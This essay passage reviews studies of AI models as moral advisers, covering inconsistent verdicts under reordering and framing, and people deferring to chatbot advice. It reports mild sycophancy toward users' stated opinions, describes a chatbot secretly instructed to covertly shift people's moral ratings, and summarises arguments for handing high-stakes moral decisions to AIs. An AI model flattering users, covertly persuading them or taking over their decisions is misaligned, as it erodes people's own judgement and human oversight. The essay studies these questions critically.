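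That selection takes philosophical skill. Economists have argued about discount rates for decades, so even a mediocre adviser can learn to flag them from a checklist. But nobody has labelled the value question when a default setting of 0.5 equates a lost liver with a missed prescription, or when a column headed "risk" leaves out a man's garden, so the adviser has to recognise it unaided. Rudner warned that scientists who refuse to pay attention to their value decisions will still make them, "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". An AI that is strong in science and weak in philosophy is likely to make more of its value decisions that way than one that is good at both, so on this premise the adviser's weakness is a reason to doubt the safeguard.

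## What philosophically weak AI advisers do with value questions

An AI can be bad at philosophy and still answer moral questions readily and convincingly. The models that researchers tested in 2026 gave ready, well-written answers to moral questions, but reversed many of them when the researchers changed something that should have made no difference. This matters for the safeguard's second premise, that people do not simply adopt a weak adviser's moral answers. The premise would be easier to defend if weak advisers gave no moral answers, or gave clumsy ones that few people wanted.

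AI systems now do original work in mathematics. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, came with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. A mathematician who doubts such a result can check the proof line by line, but the daughter who doubts a chatbot's advice about the care home has no such procedure. Researchers who want to grade the advice don't have one either, so they have mostly tested whether it is consistent.

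### Changing the order of the reasons

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Google's Gemini on 200 dilemmas. Half came from everyday life and half were of a kind that AI agents might face. Each dilemma set two values against each other and came with one reason for a proposed action and one against it. A scripted user described the situation to a model, asked for advice, and finished with "So what do I do?"

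The researchers then varied the script. They put the reason for the action first or second, and gave the two reasons in one message or two. The user favoured the action, opposed it or gave no opinion. Later, the user might mention a new fact or just talk about the weather. Each model faced 60 versions of every dilemma, for 48,000 conversations in all. The newer of the two Gemini models also scored every model's answers, including its own, on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample that two people also scored, its scores exactly matched the human scores 86 per cent of the time, while the two people matched each other 94 per cent of the time.

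With this design, nobody has to decide which answers are right. Tennant and colleagues compare it to arithmetic. A teacher can tell that a student who thinks 3 + 1 is 4 and 1 + 3 is 5 has made a mistake somewhere, even without seeing the working.

The models passed part of the test. Small talk about the weather did not affect their advice, and relevant news usually did. For instance, after advising a hotel guest to expose the resort's unethical practices, a model tended to soften its advice if he replied that he had no wifi and was leaving in two hours.

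But swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Putting the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10 to 24 per cent. The models tended to favour whichever reason came last. Three of the four also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by an average of up to 6.5 per cent of the scale, which is a mild form of sycophancy. Claude was the exception, but it also responded least to relevant new facts, and no model met every criterion.

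Suppose the daughter tells a chatbot that her father wants to stay at home, and adds in a second message that he fell twice last winter. She is then more likely to hear that he should move than if she had mentioned the falls first.

These figures probably overstate how erratic the models would be on ordinary moral questions. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small shift may often have been enough to reverse the advice. The order can also carry information, since a user who mentions the falls last may be revealing what worries her most. And the study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that a friend would have been steadier. Putting both reasons in one message is a partial remedy, because the order then had no significant effect on the average verdict. But the daughter wanted to know how her father's wishes compare with his safety, and she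 would be surprised to learn that the answer depended on the order in which she typed her reasons.

### Changing the words

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect with a single puzzle. Everyone alive must choose A or B. In the first wording, people who choose A survive, and people who choose B die if less than half choose B. In the second, people who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Both wordings describe the same consequences. Choosing A is safe, while choosing B is risky but helps protect others who choose B. Choosing B might be noble, or it might be reckless, since nobody would die if everyone chose A. The rules of the vote don't settle that value question.

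Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of answers to the first wording and 68.8 per cent of answers to the second. The Claude models gave 280 answers to each wording, and never chose B under the first or A under the second. DeepSeek's models changed least, choosing B in 25 per cent of answers to the first wording and 35 per cent to the second.

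The models avoided choosing in only 98 of 1,640 answers to the first wording and 166 of 1,640 to the second. The prompt demanded a single letter, though, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the models would decline in a normal conversation.

The two wordings are also a little less alike than Wang and Zhang suggest. The first states that people who choose A will survive, while readers of the second have to infer it. The wordings also differ on what happens in an exact tie, but this hardly matters with eight billion voters. Some models may have missed the inference. That would be an error of logic more than of ethics, but the person who received the answer could not tell which it was.

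If so, time to think should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Ge and others. The study found framing effects in conversational models, meaning that their choices changed when the same options were described in different words. It found no such effects in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Chandramouli and Gernand's own experiment used six older models that answered immediately. In one question, about 600 people in a disease outbreak, the model could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other version described the same certain option as letting 400 people die. Across four such scenarios and their mirror images, the models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points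 less often when the options were described as losses.

Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read more about the options before choosing. With four cards of extra detail, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because most of the details counted against the gamble, which would push a model towards the certain option in both versions. The safest conclusion is that simple framing effects are severe in older and faster models and may be fading in models that reason at length.

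Subtler framing may be harder to remove. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, court cases, medical emergencies and family conflicts to lean towards a particular value without naming it. In their main tests, on three small open models, this changed 36 to 47 per cent of decisions on average. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The researchers treat these as the same facts in different words, but the second phrase omits that the post is harmful. Like "safe" and "dignity", "harmful" both describes and evaluates, so a careful human moderator might also decide the two cases differently. It is harder to excuse the models for changing about one decision in five when the researchers reworded the scenarios without any slant.

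### Judging research proposals

As with moral dilemmas, scientists have no agreed method for deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for research on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored at least two points apart.

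Other researchers shared that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, shared it 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. The others included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leading models on general tests of practical work.

This is only indirect evidence about philosophy, because the proposals are for empirical studies and the researchers often disagreed about whether a technique would work, which is a factual question. No one knows whether the researchers were right, either. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, according to Baig and colleagues. The test therefore measures whether a model shares experts' taste when the experts feel sure of it. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers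 had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48 per cent at a low setting to 60 per cent at the highest.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities they gave by up to 25 percentage points, much as the order of the reasons changed their moral advice. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. An adviser with this habit would answer "How do I keep my father safe?" without asking the daughter whether safety was what she most wanted for him.

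### How the answers look to readers

Someone who reads a single answer will not see most of these faults. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and the rest by AI models. Participants guessed the source correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the AI's.

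Participants also agreed less with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, even when a person had. This prejudice might protect people from bad advice, but it would put them off good advice just as much. It also depends on guessing the source, and participants' guesses were influenced by cues such as typos and the word "I", which have little to do with the quality of an argument.

Tennant and colleagues cite *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, a 2025 paper by Dillion, Mondal and others. Advice can be perceived as expert without being soundly reasoned. A chatbot might give the daughter an excellent case for letting her father stay, but if she had typed her two messages in the opposite order, it might have given her an equally good case for the care home. Each answer would deserve high marks, and only a reader who saw both would realise that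 the arguments had not determined the verdict. Tennant and colleagues likewise criticise tests that grade one justification at a time, because such tests cannot distinguish a sound reasoner from a fluent rationaliser.

This weakens one argument for the safeguard, that people will notice an AI's blunders on small matters before they ask it about large ones. The daughter would have to ask the same question twice in different ways to catch this sort of blunder.

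Even people with a strong interest in philosophy can be impressed by AI advisers' answers. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought in 2026. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), he wrote that models generally answer high-stakes questions far more reasonably than most people would. He suspected that he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough for the job. But he also wrote that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences. An adviser can sound sensible every time and still contradict itself from one conversation to the next.

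### Recognising a value question

An adviser can leave a value question to the user only if it notices the question. When a default setting or a column heading hides the question, noticing it takes philosophical skill, so this safeguard may depend on the ability the adviser is supposed to lack.

But recognising a moral question is usually much easier than answering it. People who don't know how to resolve the abortion debate still know that it is a moral debate. A chatbot has been trained on thousands of essays that describe it as one, and could learn to hand such questions back to people without being good at answering them. So the argument fails for famous controversies and for any question that contains a moral word.

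A value question is much more likely to go unnoticed when the request looks technical. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to order its operating list to minimize patients' total waiting time. Three patients need operations of one, two and six hours. If the shortest goes first, they wait zero, one and three hours, or four hours in total. If the longest goes first, they wait zero, six and eight hours, or fourteen in total. The AI correctly recommends putting short operations first. But if enough new patients with short operations arrive each day to fill the list, the patient who needs six hours never has surgery. By following the recommendation, the hospital treats total waiting time as more important than how long any one person waits, although nobody there has discussed that choice.

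An AI might well catch this example, because scheduling textbooks include warnings about it, but it would be less likely to catch a trade-off that no textbook has described. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. In his view, people can sometimes tell when a situation is unlike anything they have learned about, and they feel confused instead of answering confidently from habit. Machine-learning systems, he wrote, extrapolate in such cases "in an essentially random way". Models have improved greatly since 2019, and that description is too harsh for the way they handle most new problems. But the hospital's adviser would still need to feel confused when it met a trade-off unlike any it had learned about.

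An adviser can also mistake a factual question for a value question. If a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, replying that it depends on the family's values would be a serious failure. The adviser therefore cannot avoid error by treating every question as a value question. It has to tell the two kinds of question apart, and the two kinds of mistake have different consequences.

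None of the studies above measures this ability directly, because the researchers chose questions they already knew to be contestable. In a simple direct test, researchers could give a model 200 technical requests, hide a value choice in half of them, and count the choices it pointed out and the false alarms it raised. The recognition argument gives a good reason to doubt the safeguard in technical work, but without such results we don't know how often the safeguard fails.

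### A rule against moral verdicts

Defenders of the safeguard reply that the adviser does not need to understand value questions if its developers give it a simple rule, such as never to say what anyone ought to do. A clinic receptionist can follow a rule against giving medical advice without having studied medicine.

The rule would have stopped the models in the robustness study from recommending opposite actions to users who differed only in the order of their messages. A model that answered "it depends" to every dilemma would never have reversed itself, but it would have failed another part of the same test, because it would still have said "it depends" after the hotel guest mentioned that he had no wifi and was about to leave. Such a model could never tell people whether a new fact changes anything, which is part of why they ask for advice.

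A simple rule also needs a simple way to identify a verdict. A filter for the word "should" would block "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" and let through "Which of these operating lists is the most efficient?" If the developers use a broader description, such as "any recommendation that depends on values", the adviser must again recognise value questions. The receptionist's rule works because people with some understanding of medicine have already decided for her what counts as medicine.

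Even a model that never gives a verdict has to choose what to mention. It could tell the daughter about falls, hip fractures and the cost of carers, leave out her father's garden, and still truthfully tell her that the decision was hers. The rule is therefore most useful when the people asking have already identified the value question and listed what matters, as a hospital ethics committee might, and least useful when someone comes to the chatbot because she does not know what to consider.

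It is also unclear whether developers want models to stay silent on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog complains of a "sanitization" that keeps models from giving their real opinions. But he also thinks that the documents in which companies set out their models' values should commit the models to following the true moral theory if there is one, and a reasonable compromise between theories if there isn't. He approves of Anthropic's wording on this. An AI that tries to keep such a commitment has to do moral philosophy, even if it does it badly.

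### Whether the weakness will last

Wei Dai has long worried that AI's philosophical ability will fall behind its other abilities. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle any debate. In philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of arguments and replies is enough. He compares philosophy to a computer that can change its output at any time. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell when it has. This is a problem for training, because somebody has to tell the AI which answers are good.

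Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new arguments, evaluating old ones, and gradually changing how one does both through experience. He thought an AI might learn evaluation from examples. But he thought there were too few examples of people proposing original ideas, and that the gradual change happens in philosophers' heads, where training data can't capture it. His worry about original ideas looks less serious now that AI produces new mathematics. But the results of *TASTE* suggest that evaluation may be harder than he thought, at least for research plans.

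In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai gives a reason why training might make matters worse. Developers want an AI to be certain that it should serve human aims. But philosophers have not settled whether there are objective moral truths, and if there are, human aims might conflict with them. A competent philosopher would therefore have some doubts about serving human aims. Training that discourages these doubts could distort the AI's reasoning about values in general. One commenter replied that developers could use one system for philosophical research and another for following instructions. This might avoid the conflict, but users would then have to recognise value questions themselves to know which system to ask.

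In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complained that almost nobody was working on the problem. He knew one person who expected it to be fairly easy and had a specific plan, but that person was too busy to publish it.

Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026 about whether a dangerous lag is inevitable, and published the case for optimism around the same time. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay from July 2026, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below PhD students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he expects AIs to get closer to them than humans do.

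His best argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection never favored people for having correct views about the nature of time. It made people generally intelligent, and some ability at philosophy came with that. General intelligence may have the same side effect in machines, especially since developers are trying to make them think clearly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson also offers some support, since he regards philosophy as one science among others, no more different from them than they are from each other. If he is right, the methods that made AI good at mathematics could work in philosophy too. But those methods worked partly because mathematicians can tell when a proof is wrong, and calling philosophy a science does not provide a similar check.

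Bentham's Bulldog has two main proposals for getting around this. The first relies on the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs on their reasoning until the AIs were slightly better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The interviewer in another Forethought podcast doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. *TASTE* supports his doubt, since it found that experienced researchers who graded the same proposals on their own agreed little more often than chance. They did better after talking to one another, so the first round of grading may be possible, but it would be slow and expensive.

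In the second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would then trust whichever AI did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, to answer philosophical questions. This assumes that good reasoning in one area carries over to the other. There is a small reason to doubt that, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were excellent at checkable tasks but near chance at judging research proposals. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the assumption may be false, and that an AI with the wrong moral intuitions might reach conclusions that are perfectly consistent but mistaken.

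Dai and Bentham's Bulldog disagree less than they seem to. Dai is worried about the years in which AI transforms science and technology, while Bentham's Bulldog mostly describes what is eventually possible and says he doesn't know when it would happen. AI could be poor at philosophy for the next decade and superb at it after that. If so, the safeguard would be temporary even if it worked. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, to AIs once they are good enough.

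## Whether people adopt an AI adviser's moral answers

An adviser whose moral answers change for no good reason does little harm if people ignore it. The safeguard's second premise is that people at least don't adopt such answers wholesale. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this prediction on several thousand people. How worrying their results are depends partly on what is wrong with accepting a moral view on somebody else's word, an older question in moral philosophy.

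### What is wrong with moral deference

People often defer to others about facts. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who teaches that there are more than four phases of matter. Her students believe her because she seems to know what she is talking about, and nobody thinks less of them for it. But it would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so.

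The philosopher Alison Hills explains the difference by the value of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it to others and work out what to do when circumstances change, while someone who defers learns only that it is wrong. Suppose the daughter lets her father stay at home because a chatbot told her to, and the chatbot was right. If her brother asks why she changed her mind, she cannot explain why the choice is right. If her father starts leaving the gas on, she cannot judge whether he should still stay at home. Other critics say that moral deference is inauthentic, that it shows a lack of virtue, or that people who defer contribute nothing of their own to the moral life of their community.

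Defenders of moral testimony reply that sensible people often ask for moral advice, and sometimes take it before they fully understand the reasons for it. A man who knows he is bitter about his divorce may do well to trust his sister about what he owes his ex-wife. David Enoch argues along these lines in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If an adviser is more likely than I am to be right, and other people will suffer if I am wrong, then I put them at risk by insisting on my own judgement. Doing so for the sake of my own moral growth would be rather self-centred.

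Enoch's argument is good, but it doesn't support following a philosophically weak adviser, because it assumes that the adviser is more reliable than the person who defers. It also doesn't resolve the question of authorship. The bitter man may be right to trust his sister, but she is still the one who worked out what he owes. So critics and defenders of moral deference can agree that it would be bad if people deferred to a weak adviser.

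Deference also comes in degrees. Some philosophers use the word only when the adviser's opinion overrides everything else a person believes, while Landes and colleagues also use it when someone gives the opinion considerable weight. The broader usage suits the experiments better, since few participants seem to have given up their own judgement completely.

### Advice from an AI that has just talked nonsense

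Landes and colleagues ran three online experiments in Britain. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas between self-interest and someone else's interests. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice on each dilemma and marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. The advice each participant read favored either the selfish option every time or the altruistic option every time. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half of the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

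In this reversed-advice test, reversing the advice moved the average answer by about 13 points. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but his advice had no more effect. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Because nobody answered without advice, the experiment can't show whether the selfish or the altruistic advice changed answers more. It was also too small to establish that the philosopher and the AI were equally persuasive. Based on a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the true difference could be eight points or more in either direction.

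In the second experiment, 490 participants answered a dilemma, chatted with a real AI called AdviceAI, and then answered the same dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. These participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those with the helpful version rated it at 38. Both groups then read the same sensible paragraphs from the first experiment.

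The nonsense made no detectable difference in how far people followed the advice. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, the selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI had been helpful or absurd. The altruistic advice had a smaller effect. Both figures are probably high, because the researchers used only two dilemmas and chose both from those where the AI's advice had worked in the first experiment.

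These results are evidence against the hope that small blunders would put people on their guard. Participants noticed the blunders, and their ratings reflected this, but they still followed the next piece of advice. After reading it, they raised their rating of the useless AdviceAI from −33 to about zero.

A charitable explanation is that the participants judged the final paragraph on its merits. If so, they were not deferring to the adviser, and they were right to disregard the potted plants, because a foolish adviser can still make a good argument.

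### Reasons or a bare recommendation

Landes and colleagues tested this explanation in their third experiment, with 663 people. This time AdviceAI was helpful throughout the preliminary chat and always recommended the selfish option. One group read the usual reasons for it. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the text the same length. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

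The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With the usual reasons added, the shift works out at about 10 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice for obvious faults and, if it seems good enough, defer to the recommendation without weighing the reasons.

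This may well be right, but reasons may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with good reasons adding nothing to the effect of the bare recommendation, or adding 7 points, which would double it.

The AI's reasons may also have been redundant. The reason to sell the laptop online is the hundred dollars, and anyone who has read the dilemma can think of that without help. Someone who sees only the recommendation may wonder why the AI made it, remember the money, and decide that the uncle will get over it. She would then have changed her mind for a reason she found and weighed herself. The singing teacher could not have supplied her own reason this way, so an experiment with dilemmas like hers might find that the AI's reasons matter a great deal.

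Rereading the dilemma could also have changed some answers. Participants in the bare-recommendation group saw the facts again and answered a second time, and some people change their answer on a second look whatever anyone recommends. Measuring this effect would have required a group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation.

There is some evidence against these alternatives. The people who read about sentient laptops also answered twice, and they moved in the opposite direction, so answering twice does not by itself make people more selfish. Participants who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none. If a bare recommendation worked by prompting thought, it should have prompted at least as much rethinking as good reasons did. But the evidence about rethinking relies on self-reports, and the same participants largely denied that the advice had influenced them.

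Earlier work by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl is consistent with the third experiment. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed people ready-made advice on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. People's judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence on them. Landes and colleagues describe a follow-up by the same team, published in 2026, which used a purported screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5 giving a recommendation either alone or with a short justification. The justification made no difference. That model is long out of date, but the result concerns the people reading the advice more than the model. It also makes it less likely that the restated dilemma alone explains the result of the experiment with the laptop.

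Explanations mattered much more in a Moscow experiment that Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) describe in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everybody else in the room had done so. The 165 participants answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group first heard six actors answer on a video call, another heard an AI give bare answers, and a third heard the AI add a sentence or two of justification. The rest answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that went against common moral norms. The AI was actually a hidden assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice.

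The AI that explained its answers swayed people about as much as the six actors did, and the version that gave answers alone swayed them less. Each group had only about 40 people, so the comparison with the actors is rough, but the gap between the two versions of the AI was large.

This seems to contradict the finding that reasons add nothing, but the recommendations were of very different kinds. Advice to take a better price for a laptop needs no defence. In the Moscow experiment, the answers given without reasons were often shocking, and participants told interviewers afterwards that the AI must be under-trained. A sentence about the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that a person merely foresees, may have been enough to make such an answer seem respectable. If people accept whatever seems good enough, explanations should matter most when the verdict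 would otherwise look like a mistake, and a chatbot that writes well about everything will rarely look mistaken.

Participants in the Moscow experiment also wrote down their own answers. When they answered aloud after hearing the actors, 56 per cent of their answers differed from what they wrote. After they heard the AI that explained itself, fewer than 3 per cent did. People apparently went along with the group to avoid embarrassment but sincerely agreed with the AI. One participant said that a choice had seemed categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the potential victims were in the same position, so this person at least had a reason to consider. Another admitted that the AI had given something of a hint but felt that the decision had been entirely their own, so people's feeling that they decided for themselves is weak evidence that they did.

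### Advice that people resist

People don't follow all moral advice equally. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, reports an experiment in which 1,168 people, most of them students, faced nine moral dilemmas. Some groups read advice written by ChatGPT, and a control group received none. Some participants believed that the advice came from a human expert. Some of the advice was deontological, putting a moral rule such as the one against killing above the consequences, and some was utilitarian, favouring whatever would do the most good overall.

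Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75 per cent when it came from the AI and 78 per cent when it came from the expert. In a typical case, this means the share of deontological choices rises from about 42 to 56 per cent. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect from either source. Wolff suggests that people readily accept advice that agrees with common norms and resist advice to break them.

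If so, people have some protection against an adviser that recommends something monstrous for the greater good, but less against one that is too rigid. An AI that tells a doctor never to break a patient's confidence, even to warn the patient's wife that her husband plans to kill her, is also giving bad advice, but that advice follows a familiar rule.

The pattern may not be general, however. Two of the eight dilemmas that Wolff analysed were not moral, including one about whether to take a train or a bus. In Wolff's second study, which used everyday dilemmas, selfish and altruistic advice both influenced people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment in which people interacted with chatbots that had moral principles built in. Those who used a utilitarian chatbot were afterwards about two-thirds of a standard deviation more utilitarian than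 a control group, which is a fairly large effect. People who reject a utilitarian recommendation that is a few sentences long may find it harder to resist one made in a conversation.

Wolff's figures also show how much people kept to their own opinions. Participants with AI advice chose the recommended option 55 per cent of the time. Since Wolff assigned the recommendations at random, people who ignored them completely would still have matched them in about half of cases. Reversing the advice therefore changed the choice in a net total of about ten per cent of cases. Landes and colleagues' third experiment suggests something similar. After reading a bare recommendation or one with good reasons, the average participant was still 17 points on the altruistic side of the scale, and so disagreed with the AI.

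But an average shift of 7 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 7 per cent of people moved from one end to the other. In the second experiment with AdviceAI, many people moved little and some moved a long way. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after an AI argued against it. The study did not test human counterarguments, so a person might have persuaded participants just as easily, but for the second premise it matters more that they changed their minds.

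### Whether the changes last

A brief change in someone's moral judgement may do no damage unless somebody acts on it before it reverts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that lasted for at least two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating four of the acts, they discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to try to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

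The ratings that the chatbot tried to raise averaged 3.2 before the chat, 4.4 straight after it, and 4.7 two weeks later, when 47 of the participants answered again. The ratings it tried to lower averaged 7.5, 7.0 and 6.8 at the same three points. Average ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

The researchers had told this chatbot, unlike an ordinary adviser, to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so. It was to ask questions and raise considerations that favoured one side, without ever revealing which side, so people were probably not deferring to its moral judgement. The comparison chats were about pets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the manager for five minutes.

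A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to go by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who generally thinks the manager deserves a 6 may give him an 8 on an irritable morning, then probably something closer to 6 two weeks later, whatever a chatbot said in between. The steady average for the other four acts doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel each other.

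Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this explanation. They split the ratings from the neutral condition into high and low, and compared each group with the persuaded ratings that had started on the same side. Immediately after the chats, only the persuaded ratings had moved. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although the downward shift was barely statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that a chatbot with an agenda can shift moral ratings immediately, but poor evidence that it can change people's values permanently. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, while the persuaded ones stayed roughly where they were. The researchers took this as a sign that the persuasion had lasted, but it means that the difference the chatbot had made was at least partly disappearing. For the low ratings, the same comparison was not significant.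 People's views on how much the wrongdoers deserved punishment also changed little and inconsistently.

### Why people hand moral choices over

Deferring to an adviser saves effort and can also be a relief. If the daughter moves her father into a home and he is miserable, it may comfort her to think that the chatbot recommended the move. Researchers call this responsibility shifting, and it gives people a motive to follow an adviser even if they doubt its wisdom.

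The best evidence comes from people who delegated a moral choice entirely. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. The choice had real consequences for more than half of the participants. They could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some only to an AI and others only to another participant.

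In earlier surveys, people mostly said that they didn't want machines to make moral decisions. Yet in the larger of Hüholt and Szech's two studies, 28 per cent of people delegated a moral choice involving a donation when the delegate was an AI, compared with 18 per cent when it was a person. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI was higher (30 against 26 per cent) and delegation to a person was lower (16 against 21 per cent). Delegation was also more common among people who called the choice very difficult (41 per cent) than among those who called it very easy (17 per cent).

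Hüholt and Szech think that people delegated to shed responsibility and adjusted their beliefs to justify it. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's moral abilities a little higher when the donation decision was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Among participants who could delegate only to a person, the ratings did not differ. Those who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. The difference in ratings is better evidence of their motives than this reduced sense of responsibility, since someone who has not made a decision is in one obvious sense less responsible for it.

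But people's own explanations were different. In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44 per cent mentioned responsibility and hardly anyone expected a better decision. The people who chose the AI may have been fooling themselves, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, or many of them may have sincerely believed that it would choose better. That belief would have had some basis, because the choice between nets and vitamins depends partly on how many deaths each prevents, which an AI may well know more about. They may have delegated a value question because it looked to them like a factual one.

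Most people kept the decision for themselves, even when it was real and they could have given it to an AI. Advice may offer some of the relief of handing over a decision without requiring people to give up the choice. With advice, Wolff's participants found the hardest dilemmas easier and felt slightly less responsible for their answers to the milder ones. A person who follows advice also keeps formal authority, so she can present the decision to others as her own while privately attributing it to the AI.

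### From ratings to behaviour

In most of the advice experiments, participants moved a slider or picked an option in an imaginary case. People may follow an AI more readily when their choice has no real consequences, or they may follow it less, because a hypothetical dilemma causes no anguish they want to escape.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, most of whom spent twenty minutes discussing a question about their health, work or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of these participants said they had followed its advice. They were no less likely to report following advice that had larger consequences or was harder to reverse. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it. Giving the AI personal information about the user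 raised the overall rate from 74 to 78 per cent.

In the control group, whose members had only chatted about their hobbies, 60 per cent also said that they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some no doubt had, but the high figure suggests that people say yes to this question rather easily, and Luettgau and colleagues could not check what anyone had done. Following advice is also not the same as moral deference. A woman who asks how to raise a problem with her boss has usually already decided that she ought to raise it. The trial shows that people are willing to act on a chatbot's advice, but not how often they let it settle a value question.

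Experiments with real money have given mixed results. Wolff describes work by Leib and colleagues in which people cheated more after advice that encouraged dishonesty, and AI advice had as much effect as human advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) detected no effect of advice on real donations. Cheating is a special case because the advice recommended something profitable, and some participants may have wanted an excuse more than an opinion.

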